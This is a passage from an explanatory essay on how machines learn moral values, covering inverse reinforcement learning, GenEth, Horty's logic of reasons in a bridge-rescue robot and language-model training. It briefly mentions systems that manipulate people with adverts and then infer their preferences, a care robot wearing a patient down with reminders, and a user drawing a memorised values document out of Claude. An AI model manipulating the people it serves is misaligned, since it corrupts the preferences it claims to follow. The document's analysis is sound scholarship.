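These remedies assume that the nurse acts optimally, or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational she is. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour.

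| What the nurse wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Annie's good health | Sensibly, with lapses when she is tired |
| Annie's bad health | As in the first row, but always aiming at the opposite of what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores what she wants |

More observation cannot show which of these rows is correct, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the nurse would do in every situation. A robot could also perform much worse than the best policy would. Whatever policy it adopts, under some reward function its shortfall is at least half the largest possible for any policy and any reward function.

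Scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that simplicity doesn't rule out the absurd explanations here. The program for the second row is about as short as the program for the first, since it only adds a minus sign in two places. The programs for the last two rows are close to the shortest possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else.

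The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify the nurse's biases exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and they call it a conjecture. They proved the result about the minus signs for any reasonable programming language, and that result alone means we can't use simplicity to tell whether the nurse wants Annie well or ill.

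An observer therefore needs further assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. A common one is noisy rationality, under which people choose better actions more often, as in the formula for choices between pairs of patients. This works for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. If the nurse regularly forgets the evening dose, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer that she cares less about evening doses. Some researchers instead model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer these along with the person's preferences.

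Observers could also look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence makes her think his hand is better. The action is the same in both cases, but the steps in her reasoning would show which she wants, provided the observer knows what each step means.

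They call such assumptions normative, and compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. The comparison is fair, but even with the right assumptions, the observer learns only what the nurse wants, which may not be what she should want.

### Learning together with the person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two other faults in having a robot watch people and adopt their rewards. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should not start wanting coffee for itself. The owner also teaches it poorly if she just makes coffee efficiently, because she never shows it where she keeps the spare packet. The paper reformulates the problem as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what that reward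 is, so she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn from her.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no other information would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

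In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made such games much faster to solve and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that some other assumption about how her actions depend on her reward must replace it. The game also treats her reward as the goal whether or not it is moral, so a selfish owner would teach her robot to serve selfish aims.

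### Learning what values mean and how much they count

These methods produce a single reward without showing how much of it comes from health and how much from privacy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn the values separately. Their method starts from a list of named values, learns each value's grounding (how far each action promotes it), and then learns how much weight each person gives each value. Their example is a driver who cares about efficiency twice as much as sustainability.

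| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × −1.8 − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × −2.1 − 1.2 = −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway even though it is slower and she gives efficiency more weight. The two middle columns are the grounding, and the weights 2 and 1 are her value system.

The method learns the grounding from experts, because people's behaviour gives too little information about the options they reject. If someone always chooses *a* over *b* and *c*, an observer cannot tell whether she prefers *b* or *c*. The experts compare two sequences of actions with respect to one value and score how much better the first is. The scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a lead of one unit in total reward corresponds to a score of 0.73. A neural network then learns a reward for each action so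 that the sequences' total rewards reproduce these scores.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proved that if the network reproduces the scores exactly, and a chain of comparisons links all the sequences, then the learned totals differ from the true ones only by a constant, so both rank the sequences in the same order. The proof covers only the sequences the experts compared, so the network still has to generalise to others.

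The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning to find an individual's weights. The algorithm starts with initial weights, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often that agent and the real one take each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The researchers tested both stages in two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses between actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The values are professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. In the other, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 segments. The percentages in the table show how often the learned model ranked two random sequences in the same order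 as the true model.

| | Firefighters | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rankings with the learned grounding and true weights | 98.7% to 99.5% | 100% |
| Largest error in a learned weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| Correct rankings with the learned grounding and learned weights | 99.2% to 99.6% | 95.0% to 99.8% |

The weights in each test add up to 1, so an error of 0.22 is large. It occurred for a driver whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The algorithm estimated them as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still predicted her routes perfectly because roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, which made her choices consistent with caring about either.

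The mistake would show up if the city built an equally comfortable road that saved one unit of time but used four extra units of fuel. The driver would gain 0.67 by using it. The learned weights would instead give her a loss of about 4 × 0.15 − 0.45 = 0.15, so a car that had learned from her would avoid the road because it had wrongly inferred that she cares about the environment.

These tests were also easier than real life. Every agent was simulated and chose by its values alone. The algorithm received each agent's exact policy, so it did not have to estimate it from a limited number of journeys. For the roads, the network's inputs were fuel, discomfort and time, so it only had to learn that sustainability depended on fuel, comfort on discomfort and efficiency on time.

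| Part of the model | Source |
|---|---|
| Names of the values | Supplied |
| Features that describe each action | Supplied |
| Scores for how far actions promote a value | Supplied by experts, or by the researchers' formulas in the tests |
| Grounding of each value | Learned from the scores |
| Rule that people add up values with fixed weights, none of them negative | Supplied |
| Each person's weights | Learned from behaviour |

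The learned grounding is only as accurate as the scores it is learned from. In the paper's description, evacuating people from a severe fire is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. The printed formula instead subtracts 0.1 from the professionalism score when she knows the building well. This may be only a misprint, but if the simulation used that formula, the network learned the mistake, and reproducing it counts as a success in the accuracy figures.

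The method also assumes that everyone understands each value in roughly the same way, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. One person may think fairness at work means an equal workload, while another thinks it means a balance between what people contribute and what they receive. If the grounding measures only workload, the second person will seem to care less about fairness when she only defines it differently. They also note that a driver might usually put efficiency first but switch to sustainability in a crowded neighbourhood, which fixed weights cannot express.

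### Teaching Pac-Man to spare ghosts

The "vegan" version of *Pac-Man* shows what inverse reinforcement learning can recover when the rule is known. In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) wanted an agent to learn from examples not to eat ghosts, even though the game awards points for eating them. They inferred one reward function from 100 games of ordinary play and another from 100 games in which the player tried to spare the ghosts.

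| Event | Points in the game | Learned from ordinary play (× 1,000) | Learned from ghost-sparing play (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| Winning by eating all the dots | 500 | 138.80 | 55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 282.49 | −970.59 |
| Losing to a ghost | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

The large negative reward for eating a ghost is what the researchers wanted the agent to learn. Knoks and Slavkovik also link it to eating ghosts, but they list the game's points in a different order from the learned rewards, so a reader who matches the two lists item by item would link it to losing. They also misprint the reward for winning as ten times its actual value.

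An agent trained on the ghost-sparing reward ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points, close to the maximum of 1,370 for a player who eats none. An agent trained on the game's own points averaged 1,676. A third program was then trained to switch between the two policies, with a setting from 0 to 1 for how much the ghost-sparing reward should count. It ate many ghosts when the setting was below about 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate settings above this threshold, it played for points while the ghosts were inedible and switched to the ghost-sparing policy when they became edible. An observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, which is an advantage over a single opaque policy.

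The researchers generated the examples with an artificial agent instead of collecting them from people. They trained the agent with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. They therefore wrote the moral rule as a number, turned it into behaviour and recovered a number from that behaviour. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, because they knew what it should find. They also gave the algorithm "number of ghosts eaten" as one of its four features, so it did not have to discover which kind of event mattered.

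In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) expect real demonstrators to follow different versions of the desired behaviour. In their Pac-Man experiment, a user chooses a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how much the rule against eating ghosts counts. The researchers suggest that a later system might learn this setting from demonstrations.

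Knoks and Slavkovik object that the ghost-sparing reward mixes the aims of the game with moral penalties, and the numbers support this. Even the −970.59 for eating a ghost combines the game's bonus with the researchers' penalty. At 2.84 per dot, the agent would eat a ghost to get 342 more dots. The maze has only 97 dots, so the agent never faces this choice, but nobody intended the rule to allow such a trade.

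One way to try to isolate the moral part is to subtract the game's known points from the learned rewards, which first have to be put on the same scale as the points. The resulting penalty for eating a ghost depends on how this is done. It is about 3,600 if a dot is worth 10 on both scales, and about 9,000 if winning is worth 500 on both. The true penalty was 1,000. Although the agent behaved nearly as the researchers wanted, its learned reward does not show how much weight they gave the rule.

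Demonstrations alone do not show which of a real demonstrator's aims are moral, so learning a separate moral reward from them would require another way to distinguish those aims from the rest.

### Behaviour as evidence of moral values

Suppose a visiting nurse leaves as soon as Annie refuses her pill. If a dose taken is worth 4 and a missed dose −4, reminding Annie until she agrees is worth 4 − 2*c*, where *c* is the penalty for each reminder. Leaving is better only if *c* is above 4. Inverse reinforcement learning would therefore infer a high *c*, meaning that the nurse gives great weight to Annie's wish to be left alone. But she may have left because her employer allows only fifteen minutes for each visit. A robot given these inferred values would then leave Annie without her medicine, even though it has no such time limit.

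The same behaviour could have other causes. The nurse may leave quickly out of habit, because a previous patient threw things. She may believe she ought to try again but be too tired for an argument. Or she may dislike Annie and not care whether she takes the pill.

A better model of the nurse could correct for some of these causes. A designer who knew about them could include the time limit in the description of the situation and treat tiredness as a bias. But if the nurse dislikes Annie, she may be acting rationally on what she wants. The robot would then learn not to care about Annie, even if the algorithm inferred the nurse's reward function perfectly.

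Machines can also influence the behaviour they learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative adverts and then infer from their purchases that they like the products. Annie's robot could wear her down with reminders until she stopped refusing, and then infer that she no longer minded.

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing. This is plausible for much of daily life, since most people do not steal or push others out of the way. If lapses are rare and varied, a large set of examples will contain far more good behaviour than bad. But the assumption fails where a wrong is common. If most carers on a ward talk about patients with dementia as though they were not in the room, a robot trained on the carers' behaviour will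 learn to do the same.

Designers can reply that they can copy only demonstrators known to be good carers, just as a hospital chooses who will train its new nurses. This is reasonable, because people can often recognise good care without being able to state its rules. A few well-chosen nurses could show a robot how to handle thousands of situations that no committee would think to write down.

Recognising a good carer still requires some standard of good care. Suppose a designer has to choose between two nurses with these records.

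| Nurse's practice | Doses missed | Patients' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds patients until they take the pill | 2% | 6 out of 10 |
| Stops after the second refusal | 15% | 9 out of 10 |

The robot will learn to persist if the designer selects for few missed doses, and to accept refusals if she selects for patients' ratings. She could ask senior nurses to choose, but they would also need a standard, and she would need a reason to trust it. If she combines the two records into one score, she has to decide how many missed doses to accept for a one-point gain in patient satisfaction. That is close to the question about health and autonomy that she had hoped to answer by observing the nurses.

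## Learning moral reasons from corrected judgements

When Annie's robot gives up after one refusal, a nurse can set a better example, but she can also tell the robot that it should have tried again because Annie has a fever and is confused. This correction includes a reason as well as a verdict, so the robot can apply it to other medicines and other patients. Asking for reasons also separates motives that lead to the same behaviour. A nurse who left because her fifteen minutes were up would be unlikely to give that as the reason a robot ought to leave.

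### Principles from agreed cases

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that develops a moral principle in conversation with ethicists. An ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions, then adds particular cases on which ethicists agree. For each case, she states which action is right and which morally relevant features are present. The program turns every feature into a duty, such as a duty to prevent harm. Each action has a whole-number score for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

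Suppose Annie refuses an antibiotic she badly needs, and the robot can try again or accept her refusal. On Monday she is confused by fever, but on Friday she is clear-headed and has decided against further treatment. The scores in this example are illustrative, with safety (preventing harm) first and autonomy second.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Try again minus accept | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
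| Monday | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (4, −2) | try again |
| Friday | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) | (4, −4) | accept |

The program subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's. This gives (4, −2) for Monday and (−4, 4) for Friday, when accepting was right. Reversing the signs gives two counterexamples, (−4, 2) and (4, −4). The program then uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule covering all the examples and none of the counterexamples.

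1. It starts with a principle that covers everything, under which any action is preferable to any other.
2. It raises the minimum difference on both duties to −3. This excludes both counterexamples and still covers Monday, but it also excludes Friday.
3. It adds a separate clause for Friday, which requires a difference of at least 3 on autonomy. Neither counterexample meets this requirement.

Under the resulting principle, one action is preferable to another if it scores no more than 3 points lower on any duty, or at least 3 points higher on autonomy.

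This principle fits both cases but is still too general. Suppose that on Wednesday Annie is confused and refuses a less important pill, so trying again has a lead of (2, −2). That lead satisfies the principle, but so does its reverse, (−2, 2), so the principle ranks each action above the other. If the ethicists say that the robot should try again, the program can raise the minimum for safety from −3 to −1, so that (−2, 2) no longer satisfies the principle.

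Anderson and Anderson's principle for assisted driving has the same kind of gap. The program derived it from six cases about whether a car should take control from its driver. One clause favours the action that better keeps the car in its lane, and another favours the action that better prevents a collision. If a driver has left her lane to avoid an object, the principle therefore supports both steering her back and leaving her alone. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine it.

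GenEth also uses contradictions. If ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, and both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way the scores leave out. The ethicists then have to add a feature or use a finer scale. For instance, an ethicist might accept Annie's refusal only when visitors are present, and realise that she needs a feature for dignity. In the kidney surveys, by contrast, the researchers fixed the features before anyone judged a case.

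MedEthEx, the Andersons' earlier adviser for healthcare workers, applied the same learning technique to patients' refusals of treatment. Its three duties and their possible scores allowed only 18 cases. The program received four of them and found a principle that gave the answers ethicists accepted for the other 14. Under this principle, a healthcare worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would do the patient any harm or deprive them of a great benefit.

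The Andersons then used this principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters estimates of the maximum harm a missed dose could cause and how many hours the harm would take to reach that level, and these estimates are the system's only information about harm. If the harm rises evenly to a maximum of 2 over four hours, for example, it reaches 1 after two hours. The system gives a reminder, or contacts a supervisor after a refusal, once the principle ranks doing so above waiting.

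### Testing the principles on ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%. On every question, most of them agreed with it.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the program's training cases, so they tested whether other ethicists shared the judgements behind the training. Only the remaining 11 or so tested how well the principles extended to new cases.

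The ethicists disagreed most about whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to use machines for such a sensitive decision. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they add that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have not reached a consensus. This is a sensible limit on what designers should build, but it is little help to a robot already in Annie's home. If the robot hands the decision to a nurse who cannot come until morning, Annie misses the dose.

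An advantage of their approach is that people can trace a decision to the clause that produced it, and from there to the cases behind the clause. Annie's daughter could learn that the robot tried again because of the ethicists' verdict about Monday, and argue that her mother's situation is different.

### Horty's logic of reasons

GenEth compares scores, but the nurse cites a fact in the correction. John Horty's logic of reasons represents such facts directly through default rules, which apply unless something overrides them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses this logic in a robot that learns from corrections.

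Their robot has to carry a parcel from the north shore of a river to the south shore over a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot moves onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. It needs two default rules:

- The waiting rule: if someone is on the bridge, wait.
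- The rescue rule: if someone is drowning, rescue them.

The "if" part of each rule is a reason for the action in the other part. Horty's logic works out which rules the robot must obey by using four definitions:

- A rule is triggered if its "if" part is true.
- A rule is conflicted if the rules the robot has accepted rule out what it requires.
- A rule is defeated if a triggered rule with higher priority requires something incompatible.
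- A rule is binding if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

Whether a rule is conflicted depends on which rules the robot has accepted, so the program tries every possible set of rules. It looks for a proper scenario, a set containing exactly the rules that bind a robot that has accepted it.

The rules conflict only when both are triggered and the robot cannot obey both. This happens when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the only way to reach the drowning person.

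| Rules the robot accepts | Binding rules if neither has priority | Binding rules if rescue has priority |
|---|---|---|
| none | waiting and rescue | rescue |
| waiting | waiting | none |
| rescue | rescue | rescue |
| waiting and rescue | none | none |

A set is a proper scenario if its entry matches the first column. Without a priority, two sets qualify, one containing only the waiting rule and the other only the rescue rule. Giving the rescue rule priority leaves only the second, because the rescue rule then defeats the waiting rule. The robot never derives a contradiction, whereas in standard deontic logic it would derive one if it had a duty to wait and a duty not to.

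### A correction on the bridge

When there are two proper scenarios, Baum and colleagues' robot picks one at random. If it picks waiting, the program removes the move south from the robot's options, and the robot chooses among the remaining moves using what it has learned about delivering parcels.

A moral judge, either a person or another program, now tells the robot that it should have rescued someone because that person was drowning. The robot adds the rescue rule if it does not already have it, and ranks it above every rule in the scenario it acted on. The next time it faces the dilemma, rescue is the only proper scenario, so the robot moves south, even if this pushes the person on the bridge into the water.

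The robot can start with no rules at all, as in this sequence.

| Situation | What the robot does | Judge's correction | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is drowning | Delivers the parcel | Rescue, because someone is drowning | the rescue rule |
| Someone is on the bridge | Walks onto the bridge | Wait, because someone is on the bridge | the waiting rule |
| Both | Waits, by chance | Rescue, because someone is drowning | rescue has priority |
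| Both | Goes to the rescue | none | nothing new |

The judge only has to say what the robot should have done and why, so nobody has to decide how many points a rescue is worth or how it compares with delivering a parcel.

However, a single correction decides every later case with the same two facts. Suppose the judge later sees a small child on the bridge and says that the robot should have waited because someone was there. The robot would then rank waiting both above and below rescue, which the logic does not allow. Baum and colleagues leave handling inconsistent feedback to future work. In GenEth, the conflicting verdicts would indicate a missing feature, and the judge could then add that the person on the bridge was a child.

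### The robot in simulation

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) implements this robot in a simulated seven-by-seven grid. The robot has one neural network for delivering parcels, one for rescuing people and one for detecting moves that would push someone off the bridge. The rules determine which network controls the robot or limits its options. The judge is a program that already contains both rules and gives priority to rescue.

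Dargasz compared it with a robot trained on rewards alone and used Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method to calculate a large enough weight for the moral reward. Each robot had 1,000 test runs.

| | Robot with reasons | Robot with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone was in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Runs with a rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Runs in which the robot pushed someone off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

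The robot with reasons learned exactly what the judge taught it. Its two duties conflicted in 44 runs, and it pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs. The robot with rewards did better because it learned that it could wait for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person in time. It also learned where people would fall in and went there beforehand. The robot with reasons often finished its delivery before anyone fell, so it made fewer rescues.

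Dargasz defends the judge's priority by assuming that the judge did not know how long people could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone in. Under that assumption, rescuing first is arguably reasonable. But many people think pushing someone into a river is worse than arriving late to a rescue, and they would want the robot to wait if it did not know the risks.

The priority looks worse when the risks are known. In another version of the simulation, a collision knocked the person on the bridge into the water half the time, and a drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step. If the bridge would be clear after one step, waiting added a 10% risk of a death, while going ahead carried a 50% risk of putting a second person in the water. The robot always went ahead. In 1,000 runs that began with the dilemma, it completed 761 rescues and pushed someone into the water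 456 times. When Dargasz raised the chance of dying to 30% per step, the robot completed 413 rescues and pushed someone into the water 450 times.

The robot's rules contain no probabilities, so its behaviour did not change. Dargasz considers this partly an advantage. If the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, a robot trained on rewards might suddenly change its behaviour, although the difference has little moral importance. But a rise to 30% may well matter, and the robot that follows reasons would not respond to that either. A designer could add a rule such as "if the drowning person can stay afloat for another minute, wait for the bridge to clear", but someone would then have to decide how certain the robot must be that the person can stay afloat that long.

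The robot and the judge could also agree on the reasons but disagree about what those reasons required. The judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge whenever someone was on it, but the robot's network had learned only not to push anyone. The judge expected it to rescue whoever fell in first, but the rescue network had learned to empty the water as fast as possible. The robot could therefore push someone off the bridge on its way to a rescue and then save that person first. The disagreement about whom to rescue first came from the reward that Dargasz used to train the rescue network, and the words "rescue them" did not show it.

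Keeping the reasons separate from the skills did make the robot easier to adapt. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, both robots mostly failed to rescue them. The robot with reasons needed only a new rescue network, and its rules stayed the same. For the robot with rewards, Dargasz had to recalculate the moral weight and retrain the whole robot. On a larger map with three bridges, that calculation ran past its two-hour limit, while the robot with reasons still carried out 568 rescues in 1,000 runs.

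### Priorities, precedents and weights

Priorities between single rules have another weakness when several reasons support the same action. Suppose a judge decided in one case that the health risk of a missed dose justified reminding Annie although she had refused, and in another that the same risk justified reminding her although she had a visitor. Now she has refused and also has a visitor. A robot that reasoned like the one on the bridge would compare the health risk with each opposing reason separately, find that it outweighs each, and remind her. But the judge might think that the two reasons together are strong enough to leave her alone.

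Canavotto and Horty (2022) developed the method that inspired the robot's way of learning priorities. The University of Maryland's *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), an announcement of a talk by Canavotto, describes it as a hybrid approach to acquiring and representing moral knowledge. The method follows the way common-law courts use precedents. A decision establishes that the winning reason outweighs the opposing reasons in that case. A later court must respect this, but it can decide differently if the new case contains a further reason for the side that lost. Neither of the judge's earlier decisions therefore settles what to do when Annie has refused and also has a visitor.

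A third approach is to give each reason a weight and add up the weights. For example, the health risk might weigh 5, and the refusal and the visitor 3 each.

| Approach | Annie has refused and has a visitor |
|---|---|
| Priorities between single rules | remind her, because the health risk outranks each opposing reason |
| Precedents | undecided, because no earlier case had both opposing reasons |
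| Weights | leave her alone, because 3 + 3 is more than 5 |

These weights also agree with both earlier decisions, because 5 is more than 3. Graff's numeric default logic (2026) lets reasons add up this way. A designer who uses only priorities can get the same result by writing a separate rule for the combination of refusal and visitor. But ten reasons on one side have 1,023 possible combinations, and any of them might need its own rule.

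In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) look for such weights with general-purpose search methods, but a few verdicts usually fit many different sets of weights. Suppose the judge confirms that the robot should leave Annie alone. Weights of 5 for health, 4 for refusal and 2 for the visitor fit all three decisions, and so do weights of 5, 2 and 4. The two sets give different results if a care-home robot has time to remind only one of two residents who face the same health risk, one of whom has refused while the other has a visitor. Under the first set, the robot should remind the resident with the visitor, because 5 − 2 is more than 5 − 4, but under the second it should remind the one who refused.

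Adding weights can also count the same thing twice. If Annie refused only because she had a visitor, the two reasons overlap, and together they should weigh less than 6. Precedents avoid this mistake by leaving the new case open, but then somebody has to decide it. That is practical for a court and for a robot that can wait for an answer. The research fund WWTF describes a project by Horty, Agata Ciabattoni and Cristinel Mateis that aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions of this kind, and to translate large bodies of rules, such as traffic codes, into a form machines can use.

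### Where the judge's reasons come from

Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the robot has favour it overall, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it. Their method ensures internal justification. For external justification, they assume that the judge's feedback teaches the robot valid reasons.

Whether the robot learns good moral reasons depends largely on that assumption. Suppose a tired nurse tells the robot that it should have left Annie alone because she complains too much. The robot would add the rule "if a patient complains too much, leave her alone" and follow it. It could then explain its behaviour clearly and accurately, but Annie's complaints would still be a bad reason to let her miss a dose. More feedback from the same nurse would make the robot more consistent but not morally better.

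In Dargasz's tests, the program already contained the judge's rules, so training the robot transferred two rules and one priority from one part of the software to another. This is a reasonable test of whether the robot can learn a set of reasons from corrections, but it is not evidence that the reasons are good. The artificial *Pac-Man* player was used in the same way, to test whether an algorithm could recover a known rule.

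Baum and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier one by Neufeld and colleagues, who built a supervisor that blocks a robot's actions when they violate a fixed set of norms. The contrast mostly disappears when the judge is preprogrammed, because the designers still write the rules in advance and the robot receives them one correction at a time instead of all at once.

Dargasz acknowledges that this conflicts with the aim of building a moral robot without first settling which moral theory is true. Dargasz plans for a person or group to eventually act as judge, but does not think just anyone should have this authority. Relying on public opinion would risk treating whatever people approve of as right. Dargasz suggests appointing the judges by vote or public deliberation, involving ethicists, and giving the robot some initial reasons that many moral theories support. These suggestions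 could improve the feedback, but designers would again have to decide whose views count and how to combine them.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which presents another design based on Horty's logic, argues that systems based on reasons do not need a single "ethical ground truth". This is true of the format in which reasons are entered, because people with opposed moral theories can enter the same reason for a rescue. But when they disagree about whether the robot should push someone off a bridge to reach the person in danger, it needs a ranking of the two conflicting reasons, or it will choose at random.

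### Who labels the facts

The simulation gives the robot on the bridge one label for someone drowning and another for someone on the bridge, so the robot does not have to infer these facts itself. Baum and colleagues also assume that the robot receives a list of the moves that would begin a rescue or count as waiting in each situation. They describe learning that list as a challenge for future work.

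A real robot would have to distinguish a drowning person from a swimmer. In Annie's case, it would have to judge whether she is confused or merely annoyed, which can be harder than deciding what to do once that is clear. If it wrongly labels her as competent, it will follow a good rule about competent patients and leave her without her antibiotic.

The labels also limit what the judge can teach, because in the formal version of the method the judge's reason must be one of the labels already present in the situation. If the designers have no label for confusion, the nurse cannot tell the robot that it should have tried again because Annie was confused. She would have to choose the closest label, perhaps "has a fever", and the robot would then also try again with feverish patients who are thinking clearly.

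GenEth is more flexible because ethicists can add features as they go. But they also have to score those features, and the scores can determine what the robot does, just as the penalty for each reminder did in the toy reward function. The program can detect that two verdicts are incompatible with the scores, but not whether the mistake is in a verdict or a score.

### Correcting cases and reading the rules

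Baum and colleagues reply that this kind of feedback comes naturally to people. Parents correct children this way, and senior nurses correct trainees. The judge does not have to foresee every situation, because she can respond to mistakes as they happen.

This is a strong argument for collecting corrections instead of asking people for theories, though the method works best for clear cases. In the kidney studies, people often changed their answers to the controversial questions, and a judge who did that would give this robot contradictory priorities. The robot must also be allowed to make mistakes so that it can learn from them. In a simulation, it can ignore a drowning person once and learn from the correction, but designers would have to teach it the rescue rule before using it near a real river.

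Another reply is that people can inspect and dispute what the robot has learned. Dargasz's program displays the rules as a diagram and highlights the reasons that apply at each moment. Anyone who saw the robot push someone off the bridge could trace the push to the priority for rescue, argue that this priority was wrong and get the judge to change it. The robot with rewards behaved better in the main test, but if it had pushed someone, there would have been no explicit priority to identify as the cause.

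Inspection has limits here too. The diagram did not show that the robot might first rescue the person it had just pushed in, because that behaviour came from a neural network. The smart home that would not evacuate also showed that people can approve every rule in a system and still miss their combined effect. Reviewers would therefore need to watch the robot in test cases as well as read its rules.

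Even so, people can dispute specific reasons when the list is readable. Annie's daughter might see that a missed dose outranks a refusal, and object that this should not apply to vitamin tablets. If the judge agreed, he or she could add a rule for medicines that do little good. If the daughter objected to the priority itself, she could look up which correction had produced it in the robot's records, but she would still have to ask the judge why a missed dose should matter more than her mother's refusal.

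## Moral judgements in language models and written statements of values

A nurse can correct a language model in ordinary sentences, whereas the robot on the bridge could learn only from reasons its designers had already labelled. A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Its training text mentions fever, confusion and refusal in many settings, so the nurse can tell it that Annie was confused without waiting for a programmer to add a label for confusion.

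The sources of such a model's moral content are much harder to trace. Suppose Annie's daughter asks a chatbot how to crush her mother's tablets into soup without Annie noticing. The reply will depend on the text the model learned from, people's ratings of earlier answers and, in some models, a document describing the values the company wants the model to have.

### Text, ratings and documents

A language model's training text contains nurses' advice, medical law and family quarrels, and the model picks up patterns from all of it. Nobody chose the resulting values one by one, and nobody can list them by reading the text, because it gives conflicting answers to most moral questions.

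Companies then adjust the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same request, and their choices determine the rewards used in further training. Suppose one answer refuses to help hide the tablets because Annie has a right to decide, and another explains how to do it. If 70% of raters prefer the refusal, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if those raters did not care about Annie's rights and chose the refusal because it was more polite.

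Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe this technique as a way of collecting an overlapping consensus, meaning agreement among people who start from different moral views. This overstates what the technique does, since three in ten raters disagreed here and nobody asked the other seven for their reasons.

Developers can also use a written statement of values in training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses.

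| Source | Who supplies the values | What people can inspect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | everyone whose writing the company collected | the text, if the company releases it |
| Human ratings | the raters, and whoever wrote their instructions | the choices, but rarely the reasons |
| Written document | mostly the company's staff | the document, but not how the model applies it |

Willison (2026) recounts how, in late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its core values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the text in training. This showed that the model had memorised the description, but not that it behaved accordingly.

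### Delphi

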